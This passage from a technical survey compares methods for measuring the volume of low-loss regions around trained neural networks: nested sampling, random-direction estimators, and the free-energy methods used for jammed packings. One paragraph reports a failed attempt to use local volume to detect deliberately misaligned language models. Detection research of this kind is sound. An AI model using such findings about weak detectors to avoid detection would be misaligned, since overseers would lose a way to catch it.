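|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | Standard hit-and-run | 1.0×10⁹ | −559.76 | −560.82 ± 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 251 | Slice-within-Gibbs | 8.0×10⁶ | −559.76 | −560.19 ± 0.26 | 0.56 |
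| 501 | Slice-within-Gibbs | 1.5×10⁷ | −1097.69 | −1097.36 ± 1.56 | 0.73 |
| 1,001 | Slice-within-Gibbs | 2.9×10⁷ | −2204.60 | −2204.16 ± 1.99 | 1.04 |

The standard method's estimate is too low at 251 parameters, the direction we would expect from slow mixing. In the two largest cases the spread is about twice the predicted error, so the new chains probably don't mix perfectly either. These errors have little effect on the estimated exponent, though. The predicted error of 1.04 implies a total drop in log V of about 1,100, and an error of 2 in that drop would change the average slope by about 0.2%.

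The largest run, on the stock-market model with a longer series of prices, had 2,519 parameters and took a little over an hour on a desktop computer. Nobody knows the true evidence for this model, but the posterior samples agreed with those from a standard gradient-based sampler.

An ordinary neural network lacks this structure. Its training loss is a sum over examples, but almost every weight affects the loss on almost every example. Storing the activations of earlier layers would reduce the computation needed after changing a weight in the last layer, but one would still have to recompute the output for the whole dataset.

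*Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) nevertheless applied nested sampling to network weights. It used 1,000 live points to compute the evidence for each of 45 networks with hidden layers, and compared the evidence with test loss. Such a run also produces the list of losses and volumes needed for λ(ε). Buchner is doubtful about using nested sampling on networks with many thousands of parameters because the total computation required by existing programs grows as d² or d³.

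We can estimate how much computation it takes to measure the exponent itself. Suppose that one live point is enough, d updates give a good draw and each update needs only one loss evaluation. Reducing ε by a factor of ten then takes about 2.3λ draws, or 2.3λd evaluations. With 1,000 parameters and λ = 250, this is about 580,000 evaluations, or 16 hours at a tenth of a second each. With a million parameters and λ = 250,000, it would take 1,800 years at the same speed. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the descent to the chosen range and the extra updates that thin regions require.

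Langevin chains avoid much of this computation because they sample at one temperature and never measure how far the volume has shrunk. Albert, Balázs and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction between ordinary Markov chain methods and nested sampling in *A comparison of Bayesian sampling algorithms for high-dimensional particle physics and cosmology*. They also found that modern chains were more efficient on several problems that people had thought best suited to nested sampling, although they were sampling the posterior, not measuring volume.

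### What theory guarantees

Dyer, Frieze and Kannan proved in 1991 that a randomised algorithm can estimate the volume of a convex body to any chosen relative accuracy in time polynomial in d, using only tests of whether points are inside the body. Like nested sampling, their algorithm multiplies the volume ratios of many nested regions. Later researchers reduced the number of tests from about d²³ to about d³, up to logarithmic factors, for bodies that are not too elongated.

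Even for convex bodies, programs use far fewer updates than have been proven sufficient. Yallup cites a bound for hit-and-run slice sampling of log-concave distributions, which include uniform distributions on convex bodies, under which the mixing time can grow as d³. With 1,000 parameters, this would mean about a billion updates per draw, while programs typically use a few thousand.

The region below a ceiling is convex for a quadratic bowl, but may not be for a degenerate minimum. For the loss w₁²w₂², the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have zero loss, but their midpoint has loss 1/16. The region is a cross, which is star-shaped about the origin. Chandrasekaran, Dadush and Vempala (2010) proved that the volume of a star-shaped body can still be estimated in polynomial time if its kernel is not too small a share of the volume. The kernel is the set of points from which a straight line to every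 other point in the body stays inside it.

In this example the kernel is roughly a square with sides of 4√ε at the centre of the cross. It makes up 0.7% of the area at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.004% at ε = 10⁻⁸. If 500 separate pairs of parameters each had to stay within such a cross at ε = 10⁻⁴, the kernel's share would be less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the guarantee would be useless.

No comparable guarantee exists for arbitrary regions. A region could consist of two large chambers joined by a passage so narrow that a chain almost never enters it. Points sampled in one chamber would then provide no information about the volume of the other.

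### Curved valleys and separate basins in networks

Rescaling the coordinates cannot straighten a curved valley. Suppose the optimal parameters form a circle of radius 1 and the loss near it is half the squared distance from the circle. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the region is a ring about 0.0003 wide, and the longest straight line that fits inside it has length 0.05. A chain would need thousands of updates to spread around the ring, even if it always moved in the best direction. Points spread around the ring have the same variance in every direction, so their covariance does not show that the region is thin. Networks have many such valleys. For example, multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. In the simplest case, the resulting parameters trace out a hyperbola.

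Networks also have many separate basins. Reordering the 100 neurons in a hidden layer gives about 10¹⁵⁸ copies of a typical minimum. The volumes of these copies all shrink at the same rate, so a chain in any one of them gives the right slope. Basins of different shapes cause a problem, because a chain making small moves cannot cross between them once the ceiling has separated them. Kroupa and colleagues point out that the number of minima in realistic energy landscapes grows exponentially with dimension. There may then be fewer than one live point per basin even if K grows in proportion to d.

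### Why batch losses cannot enforce the ceiling

Estimating the loss from a random batch of examples, as SGLD does, saves time, but the noise can make it hard to tell whether a parameter is below the ceiling, because uniform draws from below the ceiling are usually very close to it. If V = cε^λ, a draw's excess loss is on average ε/(λ+1) below the ceiling, which is only about 10⁻⁵ when λ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01.

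Batch noise must be much smaller than this for the test to work. Subtracting the loss of w₀ on the same batch cancels some of the noise. Even so, if the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, reducing the error to 10⁻⁵ would take a batch of 100 million examples. With smaller batches, many points pass because their batch happened to be easy. They then tend to stay among the live points because their recorded losses are too low.

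Using one fixed batch throughout would make the ceiling exact, but the run would measure the volume for that batch's loss, which can have a lower exponent. Buchner mentions a variant of nested sampling for noisy likelihoods, but it requires an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. The likelihood is an exponential of the loss, so exponentiating an unbiased batch estimate of the loss gives a biased estimate of the likelihood.

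A direct measurement therefore needs the full training set each time it tests whether a parameter setting is below the ceiling, and it sometimes needs extra numerical precision. In single precision, rounding errors for a loss near 1 are about 6×10⁻⁸. With λ = 100,000 and ε = 0.001, the typical distance below the ceiling is 10⁻⁸, so many different parameter settings would have the same computed loss.

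### Keeping a run near one minimum

A run that starts from the whole prior measures the global exponent, or the exponent of whichever basin its last live points occupy. For the local coefficient, the prior can be uniform on a ball around w₀ or a Gaussian centred at w₀, both of which are easy to draw from at the start of the run. The Gaussian must not be added to the loss as a penalty, because that would make the exponent d/2.

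Half the volume of a 1,000-dimensional ball lies within 0.07% of its radius from the surface, so nearly all the first live points are near the surface. If the ball also contains part of a lower valley, the live points will eventually gather there and their loss will fall below that of w₀, which is a clear sign that the run has left the chosen minimum. A smaller ball makes this less likely, but weakly curved directions then affect the slope only at smaller ε, as with any narrow prior. We should therefore look for a range of ε in which the slope is the same for several radii.

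### Atoms as a test case

Physicists and chemists have used nested sampling on a similar problem, in which the positions of atoms play the role of the weights and the potential energy plays the role of the loss. Near a stable arrangement, the energy is approximately quadratic. Martiniani, Stevenson and colleagues (2014), in *Superposition Enhanced Nested Sampling*, give the volume of configurations in a basin below energy E as proportional to

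(E − E₀)^(κ/2) / (ν₁ν₂⋯νκ),

where E₀ is the energy at the minimum, κ is the number of vibrational coordinates and the νᵢ are the vibrational frequencies. This is the bowl formula again, with λ = κ/2. A cluster of 31 atoms has 87 vibrational coordinates, after removing three for its position and three for its orientation, so λ = 43.5.

If β = 1/(kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, the mean excess energy λ/β equals λkT and contributes λk to the heat capacity. A heat-capacity curve from nested sampling should therefore approach λk at low temperature. At a phase transition, the heat capacity can rise far above λk because the system switches between states of very different energy, so the height of such a peak does not give the exponent λ.

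In *Nested sampling for materials*, Pártay, Bartók and Csányi (2012) tested the algorithm on hard spheres, which cannot overlap but otherwise do not interact. They ranked each arrangement by the smallest box in which the spheres would fit without overlapping. With up to 128 spheres, or 384 coordinates, they obtained a compressibility curve that peaked at the densities where liquid and solid are known to coexist. Finite-size errors were already very small with 64 spheres. The number of steps rose from 5.3×10⁸ for 32 spheres to 8×10¹⁰ for 128. They also warn that the sampler can have difficulty once the allowed region splits into disconnected parts.

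Martiniani and colleagues addressed this problem for atomic clusters. They first used an optimisation algorithm to find the lowest minima, then added a second kind of move to the chain, which chooses a known minimum according to its approximate volume and draws a configuration from the quadratic bowl fitted around it. The chain accepts the move only if the new configuration's true energy and the old configuration's energy in the quadratic approximation are both below the ceiling. This keeps the sampling exact even though the bowls are approximate, and it lets live points reach basins that the falling ceiling has cut off. A 31-atom cluster has about 3×10¹⁵ distinct minima, but a few dozen are enough to describe its behaviour at low temperature.

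The same method would be less useful for networks. At a degenerate minimum, the region where the quadratic approximation is below the ceiling is unbounded along flat directions, so points drawn from it would rarely have a true loss below the ceiling.

Coretti, Unglert and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Nested Sampling of Atomistic Thermodynamic Landscapes*, replaced the Markov chain with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into configurations and gives the exact probability density of each. They trained it on recent live points and used those densities to correct its draws. For eight particles in two dimensions, the flow needed up to 100 times fewer energy evaluations than Markov chains, but total running time fell by only about 30%. It should fall by more when each evaluation takes longer. The flow worked worst for dense, disordered states, where exchanging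 identical particles creates many separate copies of each arrangement. Exchanging hidden neurons in a neural network also creates such copies, although in a run confined to one minimum, the flow would not need to learn them all.

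## Measuring a basin along random directions

Nested sampling spends most of its computation on Markov chains. If we only want the volume around one trained network, we can avoid chains by measuring how far the low-loss region extends from the network in many random directions. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used this method to compare networks that do well on new data with networks that only fit their training data. They wanted to know whether training finds the first kind because it occupies far more of parameter space, an idea now called the volume hypothesis. (Evidence from other methods is mixed. Using a density-of-states method, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.)

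### The estimator

In each direction, a binary search finds the distance r at which the cost (the excess loss or another measure of change) reaches a chosen cutoff ε. The estimate is

V = ω_d × (average of r^d),

where ω_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. The formula works because a narrow cone that reaches a distance r contains r^d times as much volume as the same cone cut off at distance 1. V is the volume of the star-shaped region around the network, which Scherlis and Belrose call the local volume.

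Huang and colleagues set the cutoff at a loss of 0.1 and used 3,000 directions. They "poisoned" the training of some networks to make them generalise badly, by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, a normal and a poisoned network both classified every training image correctly, but the normal network classified 97.1% of test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%. The estimated volumes around the good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around the bad ones.

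A small difference in radius can produce this gap. Huang and colleagues give 269,722 parameters for a network of the same type that they trained on another dataset. With that many parameters, increasing every radius by 9% multiplies the volume by 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the comparison on handwritten digits and small photographs, with 500 directions per network. Adding about 3% mislabelled data noticeably reduced the estimated volume, but so did adding correctly labelled data. When they measured the loss on a small dataset, networks trained on that dataset had larger volumes than networks trained on more data. The networks trained on more data still did much better on test images, so a small volume is not a reliable sign of a bad network.

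### Why almost every estimate is too low

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible sets of random directions is the true volume. But that average includes extremely large estimates that almost never occur, so a typical estimate is far too low.

An ellipsoid with half-widths R₁, …, R_d shows why. Along a direction u of length 1, the distance to the surface satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + … + u_d²/R_d².

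In high dimensions this sum is close to the average of 1/Rᵢ², as it is for the lines in slice sampling. A typical r² is therefore close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths. The volume is proportional to the product of the half-widths, so the correct radius is their geometric mean. The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, and the formula raises the ratio between the two radii to the power d.

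Suppose that d = 1,000, and that 500 of the ellipsoid's half-widths are 1 and the other 500 are 0.1. A typical radius is 0.14 but the geometric mean of the half-widths is 0.32, so a typical volume estimate is too small by a factor of 10³⁵². Most of the ellipsoid's volume lies about 0.71 from the centre. The ellipsoid extends that far along only about one in 10³⁵⁰ random directions, so no realistic number of directions would fix the estimate.

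The samples themselves give little warning of this. In the example, the standard deviation of log₁₀ r^d is only 9.5, so a few thousand samples would look reasonably consistent while all missing the true value by more than 300 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose derive an approximate formula for this spread, but it contains an extra factor of d. The variance of the natural logarithm of r^d should be

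d²/(2(d+2)) × (variance of the eigenvalues)/(mean eigenvalue)²,

where the eigenvalues are 1/Rᵢ². This gives a standard deviation proportional to √d if the relative spread of the eigenvalues stays fixed. In a network where a few large eigenvalues dominate, the relative variance can itself be of order d, and the standard deviation of log r^d is then proportional to d.

The largest radius usually dominates the average. With 4,810 parameters, a radius 1% longer than another contributes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much to it. Fan and colleagues therefore approximate log V by d times the logarithm of the largest radius found, plus a constant. They warn that a small basin can appear larger than a bigger one if one sampled direction happens to lie along a rare flat axis. They argue that comparisons are still useful when the differences between networks are much larger than the errors, and they found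 the same trends with only 50 directions.

For a quadratic cost, however, a typical radius reflects the basin's average curvature rather than its volume. The basin's half-widths are √(2ε/hᵢ), where hᵢ is the curvature along the i-th axis, so typical radii satisfy r² ≈ 2ε/(average curvature). Using random directions in effect replaces the determinant of the Hessian with its trace, the sum of the curvatures. As we saw above, the trace can rank two minima differently from their volumes. The small estimates for poisoned networks are therefore good evidence that their average curvature is higher, but weaker evidence about how their true volumes compare.

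Because the estimator is unbiased, large overestimates are very rare. By Markov's inequality, the probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of a or more is at most 1/a, so an estimate that is 100 orders of magnitude too high has probability at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. For this reason, Scherlis and Belrose treat their results as lower bounds, and when two versions of the method disagree, they take the larger result to be more accurate.

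### Sampling flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the region is long. They draw a uniform direction u, multiply it by a preconditioner matrix P, and measure the radius r along v = Pu. They then average (r/|v|)^d instead of r^d. If P has determinant 1, this is the original method after a volume-preserving change of coordinates, so the estimate is still unbiased. For an ellipsoid, choosing P proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian, turns the region into a ball, so every direction gives the exact volume.

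They tried this on a network with 4,810 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, using 3,000 directions for each preconditioner. To avoid dividing by zero when inverting the curvatures, they added a small constant, which they tuned to give the largest volume. The full Hessian did hardly better than no preconditioner. Using only its diagonal entries, which describe the curvature along each parameter's axis, worked much better. An approximation to the diagonal also worked much better, as did the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores.

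This is surprising, because the full Hessian contains more information than its diagonal. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the flattest directions very near the network may not exactly match the directions in which the region is longest. They could not explain why restricting the preconditioner to the parameter axes helped so much.

Using Gaussian probability instead of ordinary volume also changes the estimator, replacing r^d with an integral along the line of the Gaussian density times r^(d−1). The integrand peaks near a distance of σ√d, where σ is the standard deviation, and then decays so quickly that even an infinitely long line contributes a finite amount. When r is much smaller than σ√d, the integral still grows almost exactly as r^d.

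They use the KL divergence as the cost instead of the loss, which has the further advantage of not requiring correct labels. But the volume they measure then covers networks that behave like the original one, which may not include every network with equally low loss.

### Results for larger networks

The largest network that Scherlis and Belrose measured was Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters. They estimated that a random draw from its initial distribution would match the trained model to within a KL divergence of 0.01 nats with probability about 10^(−3.6×10⁸). The negative logarithm of this probability is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits a computer normally uses to store one. Part of this figure may come from weights that grew large during training, which the Gaussian initial distribution makes very improbable, but a large underestimate of the probability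 would also produce a high figure.

For Pythia, the Adam preconditioner raised the estimate by several times the spread of most unpreconditioned samples, so taking more samples would probably not have achieved the same improvement. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

They also compared normal and poisoned versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. The poisoned network had a smaller volume with or without the preconditioner. Without it, a single outlier determined the normal network's estimate and nearly reached the bulk of the preconditioned samples. This outlier is direct evidence of the rare long directions that the ellipsoid example predicts.

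Earlier in training, the poisoned ConvNeXt had the larger volume. This lasted until around step 30,000, when its performance on the validation images and on the poison set began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poisoning at first slowed all learning, and with it the decline in volume, before the network later overfitted.

Pythia's local volume fell quickly at the start of training and then more smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose interpret this as an increase in the information in the network. But the Gaussian probability also falls if the weights grow while every radius stays the same, so the trend does not show that the radii shrank. In a larger Pythia model, the radii may have grown for much of training. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used a bracket-matching task to measure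 the curvature of the KL divergence in each of 144 parts of Pythia-1B. The trace of the curvature fell by a median factor of 9.4 before rising late in training. If the KL divergence is quadratic, a fall of that size makes typical radii about three times as long.

### Later tests at EleutherAI

EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, then tested whether local volume could reveal an architecture's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions more readily than others. Earlier work had suggested that random networks with more layers or larger weights represent more complex functions. If local volume measures complexity, these networks should have smaller volumes. The group varied depth, weight scale and activation function, with 100 random seeds per setting, but did not find this pattern.

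They also trained the networks on modular addition, a task in which networks often fit the training data long before they suddenly begin to generalise. Training usually reduced the volume, but the volume did not predict which networks would generalise. Networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks generalised.

In a later project, EleutherAI tried to use local volume to identify language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Random changes to the weights altered the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less than the aligned models', and the method separated the two groups poorly. Using small volumes to pick out anomalous inputs did worse than guessing, scoring 0.38 where chance gives 0.5. The best method based on the network's internal activations scored 0.76. The group said it had no current plans to continue this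 research.

These failures could mean that volume is uninformative or that the estimates of it are too poor. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two because nobody knows the true volumes.

### What happens when the cutoff changes

Scherlis and Belrose measured local volume over a wide range of cutoffs ε and plotted its logarithm against log ε. For Pythia 31M, the slope was consistent with d/2, or about 15.5 million. At cutoffs of 10 nats or more, the preconditioner began to fail. ConvNeXt gave a similar result between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. At 10⁻⁶ nats, the poisoned network's volume collapsed, and they suspect a rounding error was the cause.

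A purely quadratic cost that curved in every direction would give a slope of d/2. But published estimates of the learning coefficient for neural networks are well below d/2, so Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their estimator is inaccurate. With few samples, the estimator is nearly insensitive to the longest directions unless the preconditioner corrects for them. If the cost is close to quadratic in the steeper directions, the estimator will then make it look more quadratic than it is.

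For ConvNeXt, we can rule out curvature in every direction by counting. Scherlis and Belrose computed the KL divergence on 1,024 images with ten classes each. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 have nine free values, so the images provide 9,216 values. At most 9,216 of the 3.4 million directions can therefore have curvature at the trained network. If the rank is constant nearby, the limiting exponent is at most 4,608, compared with a measured slope of about 1.7 million. Without that assumption, the general upper bound is (d + r)/4, where d is the number of parameters and r is the rank, or about 852,000. The same bound holds for the star-shaped region, because the proof can use a region that is itself star-shaped.

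### Why typical lines give a slope of d/2

We can deduce a third explanation from the estimator's formula. Suppose that a quadratic cost constrains only k of the d directions, with curvature 1 in each:

L = ½(w₁² + … + w_k²).

A line in a random direction has about k/d of its squared length in the constrained directions. At distance r, the cost is therefore about kr²/(2d), and it reaches the cutoff when

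r ≈ √(2εd/k).

The number of constrained directions, k, changes the length r of the lines but not how r depends on ε. So r^d is proportional to ε^(d/2) for any k, and because the method uses r^d, the slope is d/2.

The correct exponent is k/2, provided that the free directions have a limit that does not depend on ε. With d = 1,000 and k = 100, the correct exponent is 50, but typical lines give 500. The following table compares the true volume with the value from a typical line when the region is restricted to a ball of radius 1:

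| ε | True share of the ball | Share from a typical line |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶⁶ | 10⁻⁸⁴⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹¹⁶ | 10⁻¹³⁴⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁶⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸⁴⁹ |

Each tenfold reduction in ε shrinks the true volume by 50 orders of magnitude and the estimate by 500. The estimated points lie exactly on a straight line, so the plot would show no sign of a problem.

Nearly all the true volume is close to the surface of the ball, so only lines that get that far before the cost reaches the cutoff would correct the estimate. At ε = 10⁻⁴, such a line can have at most 0.02% of its squared length in the constrained directions, instead of the usual 10%. The fraction of lines that meet this condition is about 10⁻¹¹⁶, the same as the volume we are trying to measure, so finding one is as hard as hitting the near-optimal region by drawing points from the ball. Similarly, Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity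 Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, decided against sampling directions uniformly because it can miss most of the relevant configurations.

Ji and colleagues provide evidence that typical lines in a real language model behave this way. They moved one part of Pythia-1B at a time in 256 random directions. When the movement was about 2.5% of the typical size of a weight, the average KL divergence agreed with the quadratic prediction to within 0.04% in the median case. That prediction depends only on the trace of the curvature matrix, and matrices with very different numbers of curved directions can have the same trace. The agreement therefore doesn't determine the exponent, which depends on the number of curved directions when the divergence is quadratic.

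They also used the curvatures to calculate what a Langevin estimate of the exponent would be at each temperature. At high temperature the estimate is proportional to the trace, and at low temperature it counts the constrained directions. At the lowest temperature they considered, the estimate was only 4% of what the trace alone would predict, and it was still rising as the temperature fell because no gap in the curvatures separated constrained directions from free ones. Measurements of the average loss along random lines could not have revealed this.

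### When a preconditioner could recover the exponent

A preconditioner that stays the same at every cutoff does not solve the problem. It can lengthen the lines by pointing them towards flatter directions, but on a quadratic cost their length is still proportional to √ε, so the estimated volumes all rise by the same factor and the slope remains d/2. This may be why Scherlis and Belrose found that slope even with the Adam preconditioner.

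The slope can change only if typical lines reach the place where the free directions end, which in their method is where the Gaussian prior becomes small. The preconditioner must therefore stretch the free directions more and more, relative to the constrained ones, as ε falls. If the cost is quadratic and the prior is a Gaussian of width σ centred on the network, a suitable choice is

P ∝ (H + I/(βσ²))^(−1/2), with β = λ(ε)/ε.

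This matches the widths of the distribution that a Langevin chain would sample at inverse temperature β. In the example with k = 100, about two-thirds of random directions would then give values of log V within roughly 5 of one another, out of a total of several hundred. Averaging 100 directions would distinguish a slope of 50 from one of 500.

However, choosing P this way requires knowing which directions the cost constrains at each cutoff. For a quadratic cost, this information already gives λ(ε) through the sum over curvatures described earlier, so we would not need the volume to find it. The lines would be more useful for checking whether the cost is quadratic over the relevant distances.

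A diagonal preconditioner, the only practical kind for a large network, is also limited to stretching along the parameter axes. It can represent free directions such as the weights attached to a pixel that is always blank, but not one that changes thousands of weights in a fixed proportion. Scherlis and Belrose suggest using SGLD to propose directions instead. This could find free directions at any angle, though the result would again depend on how well a Markov chain explores the region.

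### Valleys that bend out of sight

Even an exact measurement of the local volume can give the wrong exponent, because a straight line cannot follow a curved valley. In the earlier example, the optimal parameters form a circle of radius 1 and the loss is half the squared distance from the circle. The near-optimal region is a ring whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length stays the same as ε falls, so λ = 1/2.

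From a point on the circle, straight lines that stay inside the ring reach only a short way along it before the ring bends away from them. This distance is proportional to the square root of the ring's width, and so to ε^(1/4). The star-shaped region therefore has an area proportional to ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/4), which gives an exponent of 3/4. If a network had 500 independent pairs of such parameters, its learning coefficient would be 250, but the exponent of its local volume would be 375. No preconditioner can correct this, because the missing parameters are outside the region that the method is designed to measure.

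## Measuring volume at each distance from a reference point

Random lines miss most of a region's volume when that volume lies far from the trained network along very rare directions. A random walk that stays inside the region can still reach that volume, because each step starts from a point already inside. Physicists who study jammed particles, which are packed too tightly to rearrange, have used such walks to measure volumes in hundreds of dimensions.

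### Springs of decreasing stiffness

In *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids*, Xu, Frenkel and Liu (2011) wanted to know how many jammed packings exist for soft spheres that repel each other when they overlap. As with atoms, the energy plays the role of the loss, and each jammed packing is a local minimum. There are usually too many packings to list, but their number equals the total volume of arrangements divided by the average volume belonging to one packing.

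To measure one such volume, they tied a random walker to the minimum with an imaginary spring of stiffness k. The walker stays inside the region and visits points at distance u from the minimum in proportion to e^(−ku²/2). Let Q(k) be the integral of this weight over the region. With no spring, Q(0) is the volume V. With a very stiff spring, the walker hardly ever meets the boundary, so Q is close to the Gaussian integral (2π/k)^(d/2), where d is the number of coordinates. Differentiating log Q with respect to k gives minus half the mean squared distance, so

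log V = log Q(k₀) + ½ ∫ ⟨u²⟩ dk,

with the integral running from 0 to the stiffest spring k₀. Physicists call −log Q a free energy, and the integral adds up the free-energy differences between one spring and the next.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 8 to 16 disks in two dimensions. They also let the disks relax from up to 100 million random arrangements and counted how often each packing appeared, which should match its share of the total volume. The two measurements agreed closely. In *Turning intractable counting into sampling* (2015), Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues extended the method to 128 spheres in three dimensions, or 381 coordinates with the centre of mass fixed. They ran several walkers at once and let them exchange positions, so that a walker stuck in a distant corner could return to the centre. Each packing took 10 to 300 hours to measure, and they measured about 1,000 at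 each size.

### Reweighting from a known ball

Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016), in *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, replaced the integral over springs with a method called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio. It pools the points from all the walkers and works out how densely they should cover each place. If walker i contributes Nᵢ points under a spring of stiffness kᵢ, the expected density of points at distance u from the minimum is

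ρ = Σ Nᵢ e^(−kᵢu²/2) / Qᵢ.

Where the points have density ρ, each point represents a volume of 1/ρ, so summing 1/ρ over all the points estimates V. The Qᵢ are unknown at first, but multiplying each term of this sum by e^(−kᵢu²/2) gives an estimate of Qᵢ. One can solve these equations together by iteration.

The equations determine the Qᵢ only up to a common factor. A small ball around the minimum fixes that factor, because its volume is known exactly and the volumes assigned to the points inside it must add up to that total. Neighbouring walkers have to cover overlapping ranges of distance, because otherwise the ball's volume can't set the scale for the rest of the region.

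The test used packings of 32 spheres, with 93 coordinates. It used 31 walkers and a set of points drawn directly near the minimum. About half the springs had negative stiffness, which pushed the walkers outwards into places they would otherwise rarely visit. The volumes agreed very well with those from the integral over springs. Halving or doubling the radius of the ball changed the volumes by less than the statistical uncertainty.

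Sorting the same points by distance gives a radial profile, the amount of volume at each distance from the minimum. Every packing had a core where the region filled each sphere. Farther out, the share of each sphere inside the region fell exponentially, in several stages. For disordered packings, most of the volume lay at distances where that share was around 10⁻³⁰, so sampling random directions would have missed it.

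Hypercubes are a useful test because their volume is known exactly. In *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, Casiulis and Martiniani (2022) measured the volume of a 500-dimensional cube to within 10%, using up to 100 walkers with 500,000 steps each. Drawing 100 million points from a surrounding ball already failed at 30 dimensions. They also recovered the radial profile in 1,000 dimensions, where only about one point in 10⁷⁶ on the most important sphere lies inside the cube.

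### These basins have no loss tolerance

In this work on packings, a basin is the set of all points that flow downhill to one minimum, no matter how high their initial loss. Scherlis and Belrose also use the word this way, to distinguish a basin from a region of uniformly low loss. For the earlier loss (w+1)²(w−1)⁴, the basin of w = 1 is every point above −1/3, where the loss has a local maximum. The basin's size doesn't depend on a tolerance ε, so there is no slope from which to estimate an exponent. The size also gives little information about how flat the loss is near the minimum.

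Testing whether a point belongs to such a basin requires following the path of steepest descent, which can take hundreds of energy evaluations per step of the walk. Most researchers used faster optimisers instead. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, compared two popular ones, FIRE and L-BFGS, with an accurate solver. With more than about 64 disks, the optimisers almost never reached the correct minimum. They also made the measured basins too large, probably because momentum carries a particle over ridges. In high dimensions, wrongly including a few points slightly farther out adds an enormous volume to the estimate.

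The 2011 results are probably reliable, because the systems were very small and Xu and colleagues found similar volumes for eight disks using true steepest descent. The later volumes are less certain. Suryadevara and colleagues question the 2016 radial profiles in particular, although that study used a conjugate-gradient optimiser, not FIRE. Suryadevara and colleagues still found basins with long, thin arms when they used the accurate solver.

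None of this affects a sublevel region, where a single loss evaluation shows whether a point is inside. One could therefore use the same walkers to measure V(ε) at several tolerances. In the earlier example with 1,000 parameters, a quadratic loss constrained 100 directions and the region lay within a ball of radius 1. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the largest ball that fits inside the region has radius 0.014, and the region's volume is 10¹⁷³⁴ times the ball's. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the ball's volume is smaller by a factor of 10⁵⁰⁰, but the ratio rises to 10²¹⁸⁴. The region's volume therefore falls by 500 − 450 = 50 orders of magnitude when ε falls tenfold, which gives the correct exponent of 50. An error of 10% in each volume would change this estimate by less than 0.1. The difficulty is again getting the walkers to explore a long, thin region, which may also be curved in a real network.

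### Local entropy around trained networks

Bae and Jeong measured a radial profile for neural networks, using a weight that falls smoothly with the loss instead of a sharp boundary. For a network with d parameters, they define the local entropy at distance r as

φ(r) = (1/d) log ⟨e^(−βL)⟩,

where the average is over all directions and β is fixed at 100. The distance r is the root-mean-square change per parameter, so the actual distance is r√d. The loss L includes a small penalty on squared weights. This definition leaves out the growth of the sphere itself, which is the same for every network of a given size.

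The idea of measuring volume at each distance from a reference point comes from the physics of disordered magnets. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews work that links successful learning to rare regions of high local entropy, where many solutions lie close together.

At each distance, Bae and Jeong estimated the average with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of directions gradually from an easy distribution to the one they want:

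1. Draw directions from a distribution that already accounts exactly for the penalty on weights.
2. Raise the strength of the loss weighting slightly, and record the average factor by which the weights change.
3. When a few directions hold too much of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones.
4. Move each direction by a small random step, accepting or rejecting the move so as to preserve the current distribution.
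5. Repeat from step 2 until the weighting reaches full strength, then multiply the recorded factors together.

The program sets each increase so that the weights never become too uneven. As in nested sampling, it multiplies moderate ratios together instead of estimating one tiny average directly.

They checked the method on a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, trained on random data. A replica calculation, a technique from statistical physics, gives its local entropy in the limit of infinitely many weights. The estimates for 40, 80, 160 and 320 weights approached this limit. However, the comparison added back the growth of the sphere, which is known exactly and depends on the number of weights. At the largest distance, that term accounts for a gap of about 0.13 at 40 weights and 0.02 at 320, so part of the convergence does not test the sampling. The perceptron runs also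 used 32,768 directions per distance, compared with 1,024 for the larger networks.

Those networks had two hidden layers with tanh activations. One had 2,545 parameters and classified 512 points in a square into two classes. The other had 2,461 parameters and classified 512 handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. Bae and Jeong varied the complexity of the data, defined as how often nearby examples have different labels. For the points, they rearranged the labels from well-separated patches to a fine mixture. For the digits, they either flipped some labels at random or chose pairs of digits that were easier or harder to tell apart. They measured ten trained networks for each dataset.

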